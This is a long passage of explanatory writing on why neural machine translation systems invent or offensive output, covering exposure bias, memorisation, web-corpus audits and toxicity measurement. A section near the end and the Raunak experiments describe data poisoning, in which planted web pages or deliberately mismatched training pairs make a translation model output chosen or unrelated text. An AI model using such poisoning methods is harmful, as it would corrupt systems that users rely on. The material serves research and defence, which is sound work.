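*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports an experiment that inserted a meaningless placeholder at the start of the translation, so that the network had to continue from a bad beginning. A case counted as a hallucination if the translation scored at least 20 BLEU without the placeholder and at most 3 with it. In these cases the source had little measured influence on the output, even though the source sentences were good and the same network had translated them acceptably without the placeholder. A few bad words at the start of the output can therefore set off a hallucination, as a useless source can.

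### Too little text, or text on other subjects

The "Look around you" translations in the table came from systems that Koehn and Knowles trained on the wrong kind of text. They also tested the effect of too little text by training English-to-Spanish systems on amounts ranging from about 0.4 million words (1/1,024 of the data) to the full 385.7 million. On the smallest amount, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the statistical one 16.4. The neural system first scored higher at about 24 million words (25.7 against 24.7), and on the full data it led by 31.1 to 28.4.

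One test sentence, the headline "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama", shows what the poor translations looked like. After training on 0.4 million words, the neural system returned Spanish for "A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination", which sounds like a United Nations document. With twice as much text, it produced the words for "strategy" and "election", but the rest was about leaves from Ohio. At about 6 million words, the translation was nearly right, but it called the strategy Syrian instead of Republican. The system didn't get the whole headline right until it had 12 million words.

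An English Bible has roughly 750,000 words, about as much text as the system that produced "leaves from Ohio" was trained on. This makes Colbath's guess more plausible, because a system with little beyond scripture to learn from would produce fluent but unrelated sentences even for sensible input. Google may have had much more Somali and Maori text than that, but it never published the figures.

### Training that hides the network's own mistakes

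Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for part of the cause in the training procedure. During training, the network predicts each word of a human translation from the source sentence and the correct words before it. If the human translation is "We found him" and the network would have begun with "Do", the training program still supplies "We" before the network predicts the second word. In use there is no human translation, so the network has to continue from "Do", which it never had to do in training. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The network may learn to rely too heavily on the words already written, because they were always right during training.

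Wang and Sennrich trained German–English systems on medical text alone and tested them on medical text, law, software, subtitles and the Koran. Two native German speakers who had studied bilingually judged the results, counting a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. They found hallucinations in 1% to 2% of translations of medical text and 33% to 35% of translations of the other four kinds. "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") became "Do not pass it". A line from the Koran that tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", a warning familiar from medicine leaflets that kept only the word "not" from the original.

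To see why, the researchers compared the probabilities that the network gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. When the source text was not medical, the network clearly preferred the correct translation only in the first few words. After that, the two kinds of sentence got similar probabilities, so if the network started an irrelevant sentence, the later words did little to make it less likely than the correct translation. When the source text was medical, the network preferred the correct translation much more strongly at the start, which ruled out most hallucinations.

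This also explains why beam search produced more hallucinations on text outside the medical field when it kept more partial translations, even though comparing more possibilities ought to help. The figures for the better of the two standard systems show this increase.

| Partial translations kept | Standard training | Minimum risk training added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
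| 50 | 39% | 32% |

A system that keeps only one partial translation drops the verse in the example above at the first word, because 0.05 is less than 0.2, but a system that keeps fifty almost certainly retains the verse, which then ranks first once the later words are scored.

The right-hand column comes from a remedy that lets the network make its own mistakes during training. Minimum risk training has the network write several candidate translations of each source sentence, four in this case, and penalises each according to how far it differs from the human one. It then adjusts the network to reduce the expected penalty, or risk:

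$$R(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \; \sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y} \mid x; \theta)\, \Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the human translation and ỹ for a candidate translation. The penalty Δ is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a candidate that shares nothing with the human translation. A hallucination with a probability of 0.4 and the full penalty therefore adds 0.4 to the risk, and training lowers its probability. Ordinary training has no comparable step because it doesn't evaluate the network's own translations.

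With the usual four partial translations, hallucinations fell by about a fifth, from 33% to 26%. The score on medical text hardly changed. Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias is partly to blame. That seems right, but it can't be the main reason for the difference between 1% and 33%, because the same training procedure was used in both cases. The unfamiliar subject matters most, and exposure bias makes its effects worse. It is hard to say how much worse, because Wang and Sennrich applied the remedy to networks that had already gone through ordinary training, and some of the bias may have remained.

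### One added word

Subtitles and medicine leaflets are very different, so a defender of Google's reply might still argue that the Koran is nonsense to a medical system. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues had already provoked hallucinations with a much smaller disturbance.

According to *Hallucination*, an online summary of the experiment, the researchers began with German sentences that a system had translated reasonably well into English. They inserted one token (a word, word piece or punctuation mark) at the beginning, at the end, just before the end or somewhere in the middle, and translated the sentence again. They used common, rare and in-between tokens as well as punctuation marks. They counted a hallucination when the new translation had almost no words in common with the old one, scoring 0.01 or less on a scale where a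 usable translation scored more than 0.09.

Inserting a stray word could break the translation of 73% of the sentences when the system kept one partial translation at a time, and 48% with beam search. For a small version of the Transformer, the network design used in most later translation systems, the figure was 15%. These figures count every sentence that at least one insertion could break, so the chance that a particular stray word will break a sentence is much lower. The broken outputs took four forms: grammatical sentences on another subject, phrases repeated over and over, text left mostly in German, and translations that jumped straight to the end.

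Beam search helped here, but wider beams did harm in Wang and Sennrich's experiments. The experiments differ in the networks, the type of input and the definition of a hallucination, and neither paper establishes which of these explains the different results. The 2018 experiment does show that a single flaw in a real sentence can be enough to cause a hallucination. A typing error or a stray word from a web page's menu would be a flaw of about that size.

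The kind of word added also matters. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) describes a test on 200 sentences that a system had translated well. Adding "e", a very common Romanian word, usually did little damage. Adding a marker for an unknown word did a great deal of damage, and more the earlier it appeared in the sentence. Position may matter because the translation usually starts with the beginning of the source, and a bad start affects everything after it. Names and slang are the words most likely to be unknown, and people often put them first.

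Agarwal and colleagues substantially reduced the problem by adding altered sentences to the training data. According to the online summary, the protection worked best against the types and positions of words used in training. The experiment didn't show why some altered sentences led to invented translations and others didn't.

### Memorised sentences

Three Microsoft researchers proposed an answer. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the fragile sentences were those a network had learned by heart. To find them, they trained ten systems, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 pairs from a collection of 160,000 German–English pairs. Every pair was therefore in some systems' training data and missing from others'. Its memorisation value is the difference this made:

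$$\text{mem}(i) = \text{average score with pair } i \text{ in training} - \text{average score without it}$$

The score measures overlap with the human translation, from 0 to 1. The sentence "They have the same brain, and the same EEG" had a value of 0, because systems translated it equally well whether or not they had been trained on it. The German for "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" had a value of 0.94, because systems trained on it translated it almost perfectly and the others got it almost completely wrong.

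Raunak and colleagues then took the hundred most memorised sentences and a hundred random others, and put each of 30 common words in front of every sentence. In the memorised group, 51 sentences produced a hallucination at least once, compared with one in the random group. Across 3,000 attempts per group, the memorised sentences produced 431 hallucinations and the random ones produced one. The gap depends on how memorisation is measured. It was 42 sentences to 2 when measured with BLEU, and 8 to 4 with a stricter test that counts only exact matches.

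This is probably because a network can reproduce a memorised pair without learning which German word corresponds to which English one. It matches the sentence as a whole, so an extra word at the front breaks the match. Some of the most memorised examples also somewhat resemble the inputs of July 2018. Besides the gobbling, they include alternating commands ("Move! No! Move! No!") and a line of arithmetic. Repetitive text is rare in most corpora, so a network has few examples from which to learn a general way of translating it. That may be why typing "dog" 19 times was so effective at producing invented text, though nobody has run this test on Google's system.

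### Which bad pairs cause which inventions

Memorisation explains why a system hallucinates when someone alters the source sentence. To study hallucinations that occur without any alteration, Raunak and colleagues added wrong translations to the training data. They trained four systems on the 160,000 good pairs plus 21,000 bad ones, with a different pattern of bad pairs for each system, and a fifth on the good pairs alone. All five systems then translated the same 21 German sentences into English.

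| Bad pairs added | Result for the 21 sentences | Output for "That is an unpleasant situation that we want to avoid in future" |
|---|---|---|
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different unrelated translation | 7 hallucinations | "the us, in particular, is not alone." |
| 21 translations, each attached to 1,000 different sources | 9 hallucinations; 8 outputs copied a training sentence exactly | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this." |
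| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different unrelated translations | 16 outputs with repeating phrases | "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades, but the world …" |
| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | All 21 came out as the wrong translation learned | "that is what she said." |
| None | No hallucinations | "this is an unpleasant situation that we 're trying to avoid in the future." |

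The result with the football player is the most instructive. That system had never seen the 21 test sentences, yet for eight of them it produced lines copied from its training data. When one translation accompanies a thousand unrelated sources, the network can fit them all most easily by making that translation probable for almost any input. Automatic matching could easily create this pattern, for instance by pairing a website's footer with a different sentence on every page. A determined group could also create it by submitting the same joke for a thousand inputs. An investigator therefore can't tell from a copied line whether the bad pairs were an accident.

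Repeating output arises in the opposite way. If one source sentence has a thousand different translations, no single continuation can get a high probability, and the network does best by spreading probability over words that are common in all of them. The result drifts between stock phrases such as "has been in the past". Two of the four patterns thus correspond to the main kinds of invention that users see, which are fluent sentences unrelated to the source and phrases that repeat.

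A translation unrelated to its source can be alarming by pure chance. One of these experimental systems translated a German sentence about the need for stricter inspections as a speech that began "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and went on to call fighting a privilege. The source contained nothing violent, and nothing about the network made violent output more likely than output about football. A company that received a complaint about this translation would look for a hate-speech problem, when the fault lay in the matching of sentences.

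The experiment used only 21 test sentences. Bad pairs made up about 12% of the training data, and in three of the patterns each line or source occurred a thousand times. From English to German, the effects appeared in the same places but were weaker. The football pattern produced only two hallucinations, and the repeating pattern ten. Ordinary test scores showed almost no sign of the problem in either direction. From German to English, the system trained without bad pairs scored 33.65 BLEU and the other four scored between 33.26 and 34.03, so a developer who checked only average quality would have released any of them.

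Bad pairs can also multiply when one system's translations are used to train another. Developers often do this, as Facebook's researchers did for Burmese. To produce such training data, Raunak and colleagues had their faulty systems translate a million English sentences into German, then counted likely hallucinations with an automatic detector. It found 7,280 from the system with the football pattern and 12 from the one that had memorised 21 wrong pairs. In another test, they had systems retranslate their own German training sentences into English. The detector flagged 41 suspicious cases in the human translations, 120 in the output of the system without added errors, and 688 in the output of the football system. These counts are estimates, because the detector looks mainly for identical translations of different sources and misses much repeating text. But they suggest that even a system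 trained on fairly clean data can pass on more errors than it received.

### Do ordinary sentences trigger it?

All these experiments make hallucinations more common than in everyday use by altering the source, changing the subject matter or planting errors. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, avoided all three. They trained a German–English system on two thirds of a standard collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs, filtered doubtful pairs out of the remaining third, and had the system translate the roughly 1.3 million sentences left. These were clean sentences of the same kinds as those in training.

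Because hallucinations were expected to be rare, researchers used several automatic methods to select 3,415 suspicious translations for professional translators to examine. Most were fine, but 294 were hallucinations. Of these, 118 were unrelated to the source, 90 were only slightly related to it, and 86 contained repetitive text. "Tickets for buses and the subway is too expensive, especially in Stockholm" became "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station". A sentence inviting guests to open the windows and admire the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful".

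So Google's reply was correct for "dog" typed 19 times, but not for the fault in general. Nonsense input greatly raises the risk, but a system can also invent a sentence when the source is clear, correct and on a familiar subject. Such cases are rare. The 294 cases are about one in 4,400 of the 1.3 million sentences, though this is a minimum because the translators checked only a small selection. The test also covered only one language pair, a well-resourced one. Later studies have compared rates across many languages.

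Guerreiro and colleagues also checked whether the invented sentences were copies, as the football experiment might suggest. Of 44 different translations with no connection to the source, only four matched a training sentence exactly. The others contained long stretches of text that occurred often in the training data. The 150,000 sons of Gershon fit this pattern better than they fit pure copying, since the network joined familiar material in a new way.

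The average probability the system assigned to its words was the best warning sign of a hallucination when there was no human translation for comparison. Hallucinations tended to have low values, so real ones usually have a lower probability than the memorised verse in the example above. Most were also unstable. When the researchers translated the sentence ten more times with random parts of the network switched off, they could usually find a correct version among the results. They attributed most hallucinations to bad luck during generation rather than a deep defect. The fully detached ones were the hardest to replace, perhaps because the system had learned those lines most strongly from its training data.

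## What was found in the training data, 2018 to 2026

The usual explanation for an obscene or offensive translation is that the system learned it from bad training text. Google attributed the slurs for "gay" to existing translations on the web, and Colbath suspected that training on the Bible had produced the prophecies of 2018. The companies don't publish the text they train on, so outsiders can check this only indirectly, by examining public corpora that researchers build from the same web with similar methods.

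Blaming the training data for a bad translation can mean that the data contains problematic text, that the translation resembles that text, or that the translation changes when the text is removed. Only the last would show that the text causes the problem, and it is much harder to test than the other two.

### From web page to sentence pair

Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues documented the whole process for one public collection in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025). They started with 4.5 petabytes of web pages from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl, two organisations that copy large parts of the web. Their software dropped known junk sites, such as automatically generated lists of phone numbers, and then pages whose code contained traces of a translation tool. It extracted the main text from the rest. A later step removed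 pages whose addresses appear on a public list of adult sites.

These filters check a page's address or code, not its wording. They miss adult sites that are not on the list, explicit stories on ordinary forums, and machine translations pasted in by hand, which leave no trace in the page's code.

Next, a classifier predicts the language of each document. Burchell and colleagues discarded documents whose most likely language had a probability below 0.5. But a classifier can only choose among the languages it was trained on, so it may label an unfamiliar language as one that looks similar. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) found that much of the "Hawaiian" in mC4, a collection from Google researchers, was Twi, a language of Ghana. Colbath thought Google was short of text in several languages, including Hawaiian.

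Software then has to identify which pages are translations of each other and match their sentences. CCAligned, a collection of sentence pairs from Common Crawl, draws on pages whose addresses were the same except for a language code. Its software split the text at line breaks and matched the lines by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, with no further filtering. This works if a site translates its pages line by line. If the German version of a page has different products or an older article, the software may match lines that are similar but not translations.

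In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) read 200 German–English sentence pairs that such matching had produced for ParaCrawl, another web-crawled collection, before any cleaning. Only 23% were acceptable. In 41% the two sentences were not translations of each other, and in another 23% at least one side was in the wrong language. The rest were mostly untranslated or very short.

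Filters remove much of this. Burchell and colleagues' software found 1.28 billion sentence pairs, and 380 million remained after filtering and removing duplicates. But the number remaining ranged from 29 million for Finnish to 273,000 for Sinhala, and a developer with so little Sinhala has a strong reason to keep doubtful pairs.

### Hand checks of 205 corpora

Kreutzer and colleagues looked at what was left in five published collections. Each collection has a separate corpus for each language or language pair. The researchers drew 100 random lines from each of 205 corpora, or all the lines if there were fewer. Fifty-one volunteers, who together knew about 70 languages, sorted the lines into correct text, wrong translations, text in the wrong language and material that was not language. They also flagged offensive and pornographic lines. For languages that none of them knew, they relied on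 dictionaries and web searches.

The averages below give every language equal weight. OSCAR and mC4 contain text in single languages, so they can't have wrong translations.

| Collection | Correct | Wrong translation | Wrong language | Not language | Pornographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29% | 29% | 9% | 31% | 5.3% |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 19% | 3% | 1% | 0.6% |
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 68% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
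| OSCAR | 87% | – | 6% | 7% | 0.5% |
| mC4 | 72% | – | 16% | 11% | 0.4% |

The volunteers found no correct lines in 15 of the 205 corpora, and fewer than half the lines were correct in 87. The true quality is probably lower, because the instructions asked for leniency towards translation mistakes. Builders could easily miss the poor quality because they tested their collections mainly on large languages. CCAligned's builders, for example, tested their sentence pairs on six European languages. When Kreutzer and colleagues weighted the languages by size, the correct share of CCAligned rose from 29% to 54%.

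WikiMatrix, which is drawn from Wikipedia, had no pornography in the sample, but two thirds of its pairs were wrong. Wikipedia articles on the same subject are seldom translations of each other, so the software often matched sentences that had the same structure but different facts. It paired an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A network trained on enough such pairs could learn to replace one country's leader with another's. That would look like political bias to a reader, although neither sentence in the pair is offensive or untrue.

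### Adult sites

CCAligned had by far the most pornography. According to the paper, pornography made up more than 10% of the sample in 11 languages, although the detailed results show only nine. The highest shares were 24% for Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, and 18% for Wolof, spoken in Senegal. Latvian and Nepali had 14% each. These figures are rough, because 14 lines in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true share of about 8% to 22%.

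Operators of adult and spam sites often use software to translate their whole site into dozens of languages, with page addresses that differ only in the language code. A collection that pairs pages by their addresses is therefore especially likely to include these sites. In a language with few other websites, the machine-translated pages can easily outnumber genuine translations.

Pornography in a corpus can teach a network to translate innocent sentences into obscene ones when innocent sentences are paired with explicit ones. If both sides of a pair are explicit and match, the network learns to translate explicit text correctly. Kreutzer and colleagues did not separately count pairs of innocent and explicit sentences, but their figures give some idea of how often pornography occurred in faulty pairs. Only 2% of the Oromo pairs were correct and 24% were pornographic, so at least 22% were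 both pornographic and faulty. None of the Wolof pairs were correct, so all the pornographic ones were faulty. For Latvian, 59% of the pairs were correct, and these might have included every pornographic pair.

Larger languages also have this problem. About 5% of the Spanish sample was pornographic. If that rate held across CCAligned's 98 million Spanish pairs, nearly five million would be pornographic, many times the 22,000 pairs in the entire Oromo corpus. But Spanish also has tens of millions of other pairs from which the network can learn to translate ordinary words, while Oromo has almost none.

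Offensive text other than pornography was rare, averaging 0.14% in OSCAR and 0.01% in CCAligned, and the ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix samples contained none. The audit therefore supports contaminated data as an explanation for sexual output much better than for slurs. It may have missed some slurs, though, because a volunteer with a dictionary will recognise an advertisement for a porn site more easily than an insult in an unfamiliar language.

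The Swedish sample from CCAligned also contained no pornography, and 97% of its pairs were correct. Because the sample had only 100 pairs, pornography could still make up as much as about 3% of the Swedish data, or some 375,000 pairs. But the obscenities in Amazon's Swedish shop could have come from choosing the wrong sense of an ambiguous word, even if the training data contained no pornography.

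The Forward's *Google Translate for Yiddish?* describes explicit results that came from a correct translation. A Google search for "meydlekh", the Yiddish word for "girls", once returned pornographic sites and escort listings. The search engine had translated the word into English and searched for "girls", and English sites crowded out the few Yiddish ones. Someone who saw only the results might have concluded that the Yiddish web was full of pornography.

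### What newer filters leave in

Newer collections have less pornography, at least in the languages that researchers have checked. Burchell and colleagues, who used the list of adult sites, found about 0% to 3% in most of the 22 languages they sampled. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) had native or fluent speakers read documents in 23 languages from the next version of the collection. They found pornography in less than 2% of the documents in most languages, but in 2% to 4% of those in Finnish, which would be one to two million of the collection's 49 million Finnish documents. Phrases typical of adult and betting sites were also more prominent than in the previous version, notably in European languages.

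The 23 languages that Oepen and colleagues checked included none of the nine with more than 10% pornography in CCAligned, so these figures don't show that the problem has improved where it was worst.

Developers of LLMs also filter large languages more thoroughly than small ones. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a collection of web text whose builders, like Burchell and colleagues, used a blocklist of web addresses to remove adult sites. *Apertus* (2025) describes an openly documented LLM whose developers took text in 1,811 languages from FineWeb2 but filtered out toxic content in only the 20 best-resourced. They did not filter toxic content from the others because the amount of text drops off so quickly that they would have had too little left. For small languages, the blocklist may therefore be the main protection against explicit text.

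### Machine translations in the training text

Websites have been publishing machine translations since the late 1990s, and web crawlers collect them. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, estimated how common they are by counting how many languages each sentence appears in. They took a large collection of sentence pairs from Common Crawl and joined the pairs that shared a sentence. For example, if "hello" is paired with both Spanish "hola" and Portuguese "olá", the three form one group. The resulting groups contained 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

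Of the sentences for which the software had found a translation, 57% belonged to groups of three or more languages. Only 9.4% of all English sentences and 17.5% of all French sentences had a translation, and human translators can also produce translations in three languages. News reports sometimes wrongly cite the 57% figure as showing that more than half the web is machine translated.

Thompson and colleagues inferred machine translation from the quality of the text. They scored a million sentence pairs in each of eight translation directions with a program that estimates quality without a human reference translation. Sentences that appeared in only two languages scored 74.5 on average, and those in eight or more scored 68.3. Professional translations would be unlikely to get worse because a site offered more languages, so software probably did most of the translating. Sentences that appeared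 in many languages were also most common in languages with little text. In the ten languages with the least text, a translated sentence appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most.

The kind of text also changed with the number of languages. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and the share of conversation and opinion rose from 22.5% in two-language groups to 40.1% in groups of eight or more. The researchers looked up 100 of these sentences online. Most came from shallow articles with titles like "six tips for new boat owners", apparently written in English to attract advertising and then translated in bulk. The 20 topics did not include adult content, so the study doesn't show how much of it spread in the same way.

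The software that pairs sentences makes the problem worse. Thompson and colleagues tested LASER, which produced the numerical representations used in CCAligned and WikiMatrix, on sentences that had both human and machine translations. It rated the machine translations about 2.8% closer to the source on average. A human translator may restructure a sentence or choose an idiom, while a machine usually stays near the original wording. A filter that keeps only the closest matches will therefore tend to keep machine output and discard some good human translations.

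All the pages in this study date from 2020 or earlier. A more recent audit, reported in *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), examined all 143,708 pages labelled as Yiddish in mC4. It identified 42.2% as genuine Yiddish from known sources, at least 29.8% as machine translated and 21.9% as Hebrew, which uses the same script.

To find the machine translations, the researchers looked for language codes in web addresses and counted how many other languages each site appeared in. A sample of 50 suspected sites averaged 25 language editions, whereas native Yiddish sites had at most one or two. Most of the suspected sites offered gambling, games, explicit content or mass-produced articles. The researchers considered this content good evidence of machine translation in itself, because most of today's native speakers belong to strictly Orthodox Jewish communities, and hardly anyone would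 publish such material for them in Yiddish. Adult content and machine translation thus often appeared on the same pages. mC4's builders had removed pages containing words on a list of bad words, but such a list does little in a language it does not cover.

Wikipedia, which many developers treat as a reliable source, can also contain invented translations. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reported in March 2026 that editors had restricted several paid contributors who used AI to translate articles into other languages. Some translations had unsourced sentences or misplaced citations, and others had paragraphs based on unrelated material. This matters most for languages with little other text. Wikipedia supplied at least a quarter of the documents for more than 20 languages in the HPLT collection described by Burchell and colleagues. Oepen and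 colleagues reduced that number to seven by removing duplicates more thoroughly. If nobody notices an invented sentence in one of these Wikipedias, later systems will learn it as ordinary human writing.

### Scripture and subtitles

Religious text is plentiful because churches and missionaries translate it into languages that few others publish in. Oepen and colleagues found up to 25 languages, many of them African, in which biblical websites supplied more than half the documents. Another source is JW300, a collection of parallel text from the Jehovah's Witnesses website. Kreutzer and colleagues found that 48 of its 417 language codes stood for sign languages, although the text was in spoken languages, mostly English or Spanish. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) reports Bible translations in Amharic, Arabic and other unrelated languages among text labelled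 as Indian Ocean creoles.

The style carries over because a network learns how likely each word is from its training text. In an example with made-up numbers, "Lord" follows "the" 5% of the time in scripture and 0.05% of the time elsewhere. In a corpus that is 60% scripture, the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.0005, or about 3%, compared with about 0.1% in a corpus that is 1% scripture. A network trained on the first corpus is therefore about thirty times as likely to write "Lord" after "the", before it takes the source sentence into account. A clear source sentence will usually correct this, but a string of repeated syllables can't.

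Subtitles made up about 84% of the sentences in Koehn and Knowles' German–English data. Film characters swear, threaten and insult each other in short lines, and subtitlers have so little space that they often translate the tone of a remark rather than its words. A mild exclamation in one language may therefore be paired with a strong one in the other. If the software matches a line with the translation of a neighbouring line, a harmless question could be paired with a threat. None of the audits examined subtitles, so how often this happens is unknown.

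Developers have good reasons to keep both scripture and short lines. For a small language, removing scripture might remove most of the corpus. Khayrallah and Koehn added segments of up to five words from subtitles, religious text, medicine leaflets and software to the training data of a German–English system, and its score rose slightly as long as the additions did not exceed 20% of the original data.

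Researchers can most easily show that output resembles training text when they have both. Guerreiro and colleagues could search their own training data, and found that the invented sentences about hotel locations and friendly staff shared long stretches of text with it. Travel sites are a typical source of such text. Burchell and colleagues found that hotel phrases were among the most frequent in their larger parallel corpora.

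For the services in the news, outsiders can only compare the output with public collections. The mention of the sons of Gershon clearly points to scripture. A Somali string was translated as an order to cut off a penis, which might have come from a porn site, a violent film or a passage about circumcision. Kreutzer and colleagues' Somali sample from ParaCrawl contained no pornography, and 81% of its pairs were correct. This doesn't show what was in Google's training data, because Google may have used quite different Somali text.

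### Planted text and user suggestions

All of this contamination could be accidental, but anyone who can publish a web page can also try to influence a corpus deliberately, which researchers call data poisoning. *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (2020) showed that false translations on bilingual web pages could get through the software that built ParaCrawl, including its filters. *Putting words into the system's mouth* (2021) showed that planted text in a single language could also change how a system translated a chosen phrase, because many developers machine-translate single-language text to make extra training pairs. The 2021 study suggests that companies could limit their use of crawled text or stop making pairs this way, though either would leave them with less training data.

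These were experiments on the researchers' own systems. They make sabotage a realistic explanation, but they are not evidence that anyone sabotaged a public service. No published investigation has traced an offensive translation in the news to a planted web page.

User suggestions can alter a translation sooner, since nobody has to wait for a crawler. The best evidence that they can change a public translation is still the Microsoft executive's account of how "Daesh" became "Saudi Arabia". Honest mistakes can also get through. Teach You Backwards found that Google Translate gave the French farewell "à tout à l'heure" ("see you later") as "right away", with a badge indicating that users had verified it. If users can approve a wrong translation of such a common phrase, a few of them might also be able to insert an insult deliberately, at least for a phrase that others seldom check.

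### Does changing the data change the output?

To test this, Khayrallah and Koehn trained German–English systems on good official text and news commentary, about 83 million words per language, then trained others with one type of faulty text mixed in. The table shows the BLEU scores when there was as much faulty text as good text.

| Text added | Neural | Statistical |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 24.0 |
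| Good sentences paired at random | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| German with French translations | 25.0 | 23.4 |
| German left untranslated | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Raw web-crawled pairs | 17.3 | 25.2 |

The raw web text slightly improved the statistical system and badly damaged the neural one. The statistical system uses a table of counts, in which random errors are spread over many entries and seldom outnumber the right translation. The neural network was more vulnerable to errors with a pattern. Sentences left in German all fit the same simple rule, which is to copy the source. When they amounted to 20% of the good data, 60% of the neural system's translations were exact copies of the German, while the statistical system copied at most one sentence.

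Untranslated sentences made up only 4% of the raw web text that the researchers had read. But adding an amount equal to 5% of the good data reduced the neural system's score to 17.6, almost the same as adding the whole web crawl. A fault that an audit rarely finds may therefore do most of the harm. Randomly mismatched sentence pairs are common but may have little effect on the average score, though they can still make a system invent text, as Raunak and colleagues showed by planting errors.

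These experiments show that faulty training text can cause copying and invented sentences, but neither used pornography or slurs. The other evidence is less direct. Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit results with the translation quality of a system trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. Across 21 languages, the share of correct lines had a rank correlation of 0.44 with translation quality (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.66 for the amount of data and 0.73 for the estimated number of correct lines, which combines the two measures. Data quality therefore matters as well as quantity, but languages with bad data differ from others in many ways, and the comparison did not measure offensive output.

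Costa-jussà and colleagues measured added toxicity and found that the output languages with the most of it tended to be low-resource ones. These languages also have the dirtiest corpora, so the toxicity could come from the training data. It could also come from a shortage of data, because a network trained on little text in a language is more likely to produce words that the source doesn't support.

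Katz and colleagues came closer to a test by continuing to train Llama 3.1, an LLM from Meta, on Yiddish books, newspapers and forums that they had checked themselves. Yiddish has many words from Hebrew and Aramaic, which are about a third as common on machine-translated pages as on native ones. In translations from English, these words made up 1.6% of the original model's content words and 4.7% of the retrained model's, compared with 6.2% in human translations. The training text clearly affected the choice of words. But the retrained model was trained on far more Yiddish as well as cleaner Yiddish, and the researchers did not undo Llama's original training, so the result doesn't show what cleaning alone would do.

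The obvious way to test whether explicit training text causes explicit translations is to train two systems on the same corpus, but for one of them first remove the sentence pairs with explicit wording on only one side, and then have both translate the same innocent sentences. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a translation system for 200 languages, proposes a filter of this kind. None of the audits retrained a system without the pornographic text it had found. They show that the corpora contain such text, in large amounts for some languages, but not how many obscene translations it causes. Even a perfect filter would not have prevented the obscene translation of Xi Jinping's name, which Facebook traced to a word missing from its data.

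## Measuring and reducing invented and toxic output, 2022 to 2026

Average quality scores barely changed in response to the errors that Raunak and colleagues planted, and they may barely change when a translation adds an insult. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a report from Meta on translation for 1,600 languages, gives a harmless example. A system translated the Swedish for "One of the cucumbers grew bigger" as "One of the tomatoes grew bigger". This is a serious error under the guidelines for human raters, but it barely lowers automatic scores because almost every other word is right. To find out how often a system adds insults, or whether a remedy works, researchers have to count the insults separately.

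### Word lists for 200 languages

Meta's researchers built the first tool for detecting toxic output in many languages as part of *No Language Left Behind*. Professional translators rendered a list of offensive English terms into each of 200 languages, using a form that gave each term's part of speech, level of formality and offensive dictionary sense. They could add inflected forms and about forty terms with no English equivalent. If a word was offensive only in some contexts, they could enter a less ambiguous short phrase instead.

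The lists contain profanities, common insults, pornographic terms, hate speech, words used for bullying, and names for body parts associated with sex. The median list has 143 entries, but lengths range from 36 to 6,078, partly because of differences in grammar. The Czech list has 2,534 entries because Czech words take many different endings.

The software flags a translation for added toxicity if the translation contains at least one listed term and the source contains none. It matches only whole words, so "bass" isn't flagged for the shorter word inside it. Languages such as Burmese and Chinese don't put spaces between words, so the software first has to split the text into pieces, which is less reliable.

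A classifier trained on labelled examples could assess whole sentences instead of single words. But few languages have enough examples, and earlier research had found that such classifiers wrongly associate the language of minority groups with toxicity. A word list is cruder, but anyone can see which word caused a sentence to be flagged.

### Half a million sentences about people

Ordinary test sentences rarely produce insults, so Costa-jussà and colleagues used HolisticBias, a collection of 472,991 English sentences that were more likely to. Most combine one of 26 templates with one of 30 nouns and one of nearly 600 descriptors. "I am a disabled parent", for example, puts "disabled" and "parent" into the template "I am a …". The descriptors cover 13 demographic axes, such as ability, race and sexual orientation. None of the English sentences contains a listed term, so any listed term in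 a translation was added by the system.

The researchers translated the whole collection into 164 languages with a 3.3-billion-parameter version of the No Language Left Behind system. They left out 36 other languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Burmese, mostly because the software could not separate words reliably.

The share of flagged translations ranged from 0% to 5%, depending on the language. The upper limit partly reflects the method, because the researchers removed languages above 5%, attributing their high rates to faulty lists. The average was 0.36%, and all but 13 languages were below 1%. Six were above 2%: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. All of these except Tswana and Indonesian are low-resource languages.

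The rate of added insults in a language had almost no correlation with the general quality of its translations (−0.06, where 0 means no relationship). A developer therefore can't assume that a system with good quality scores in a language rarely adds insults.

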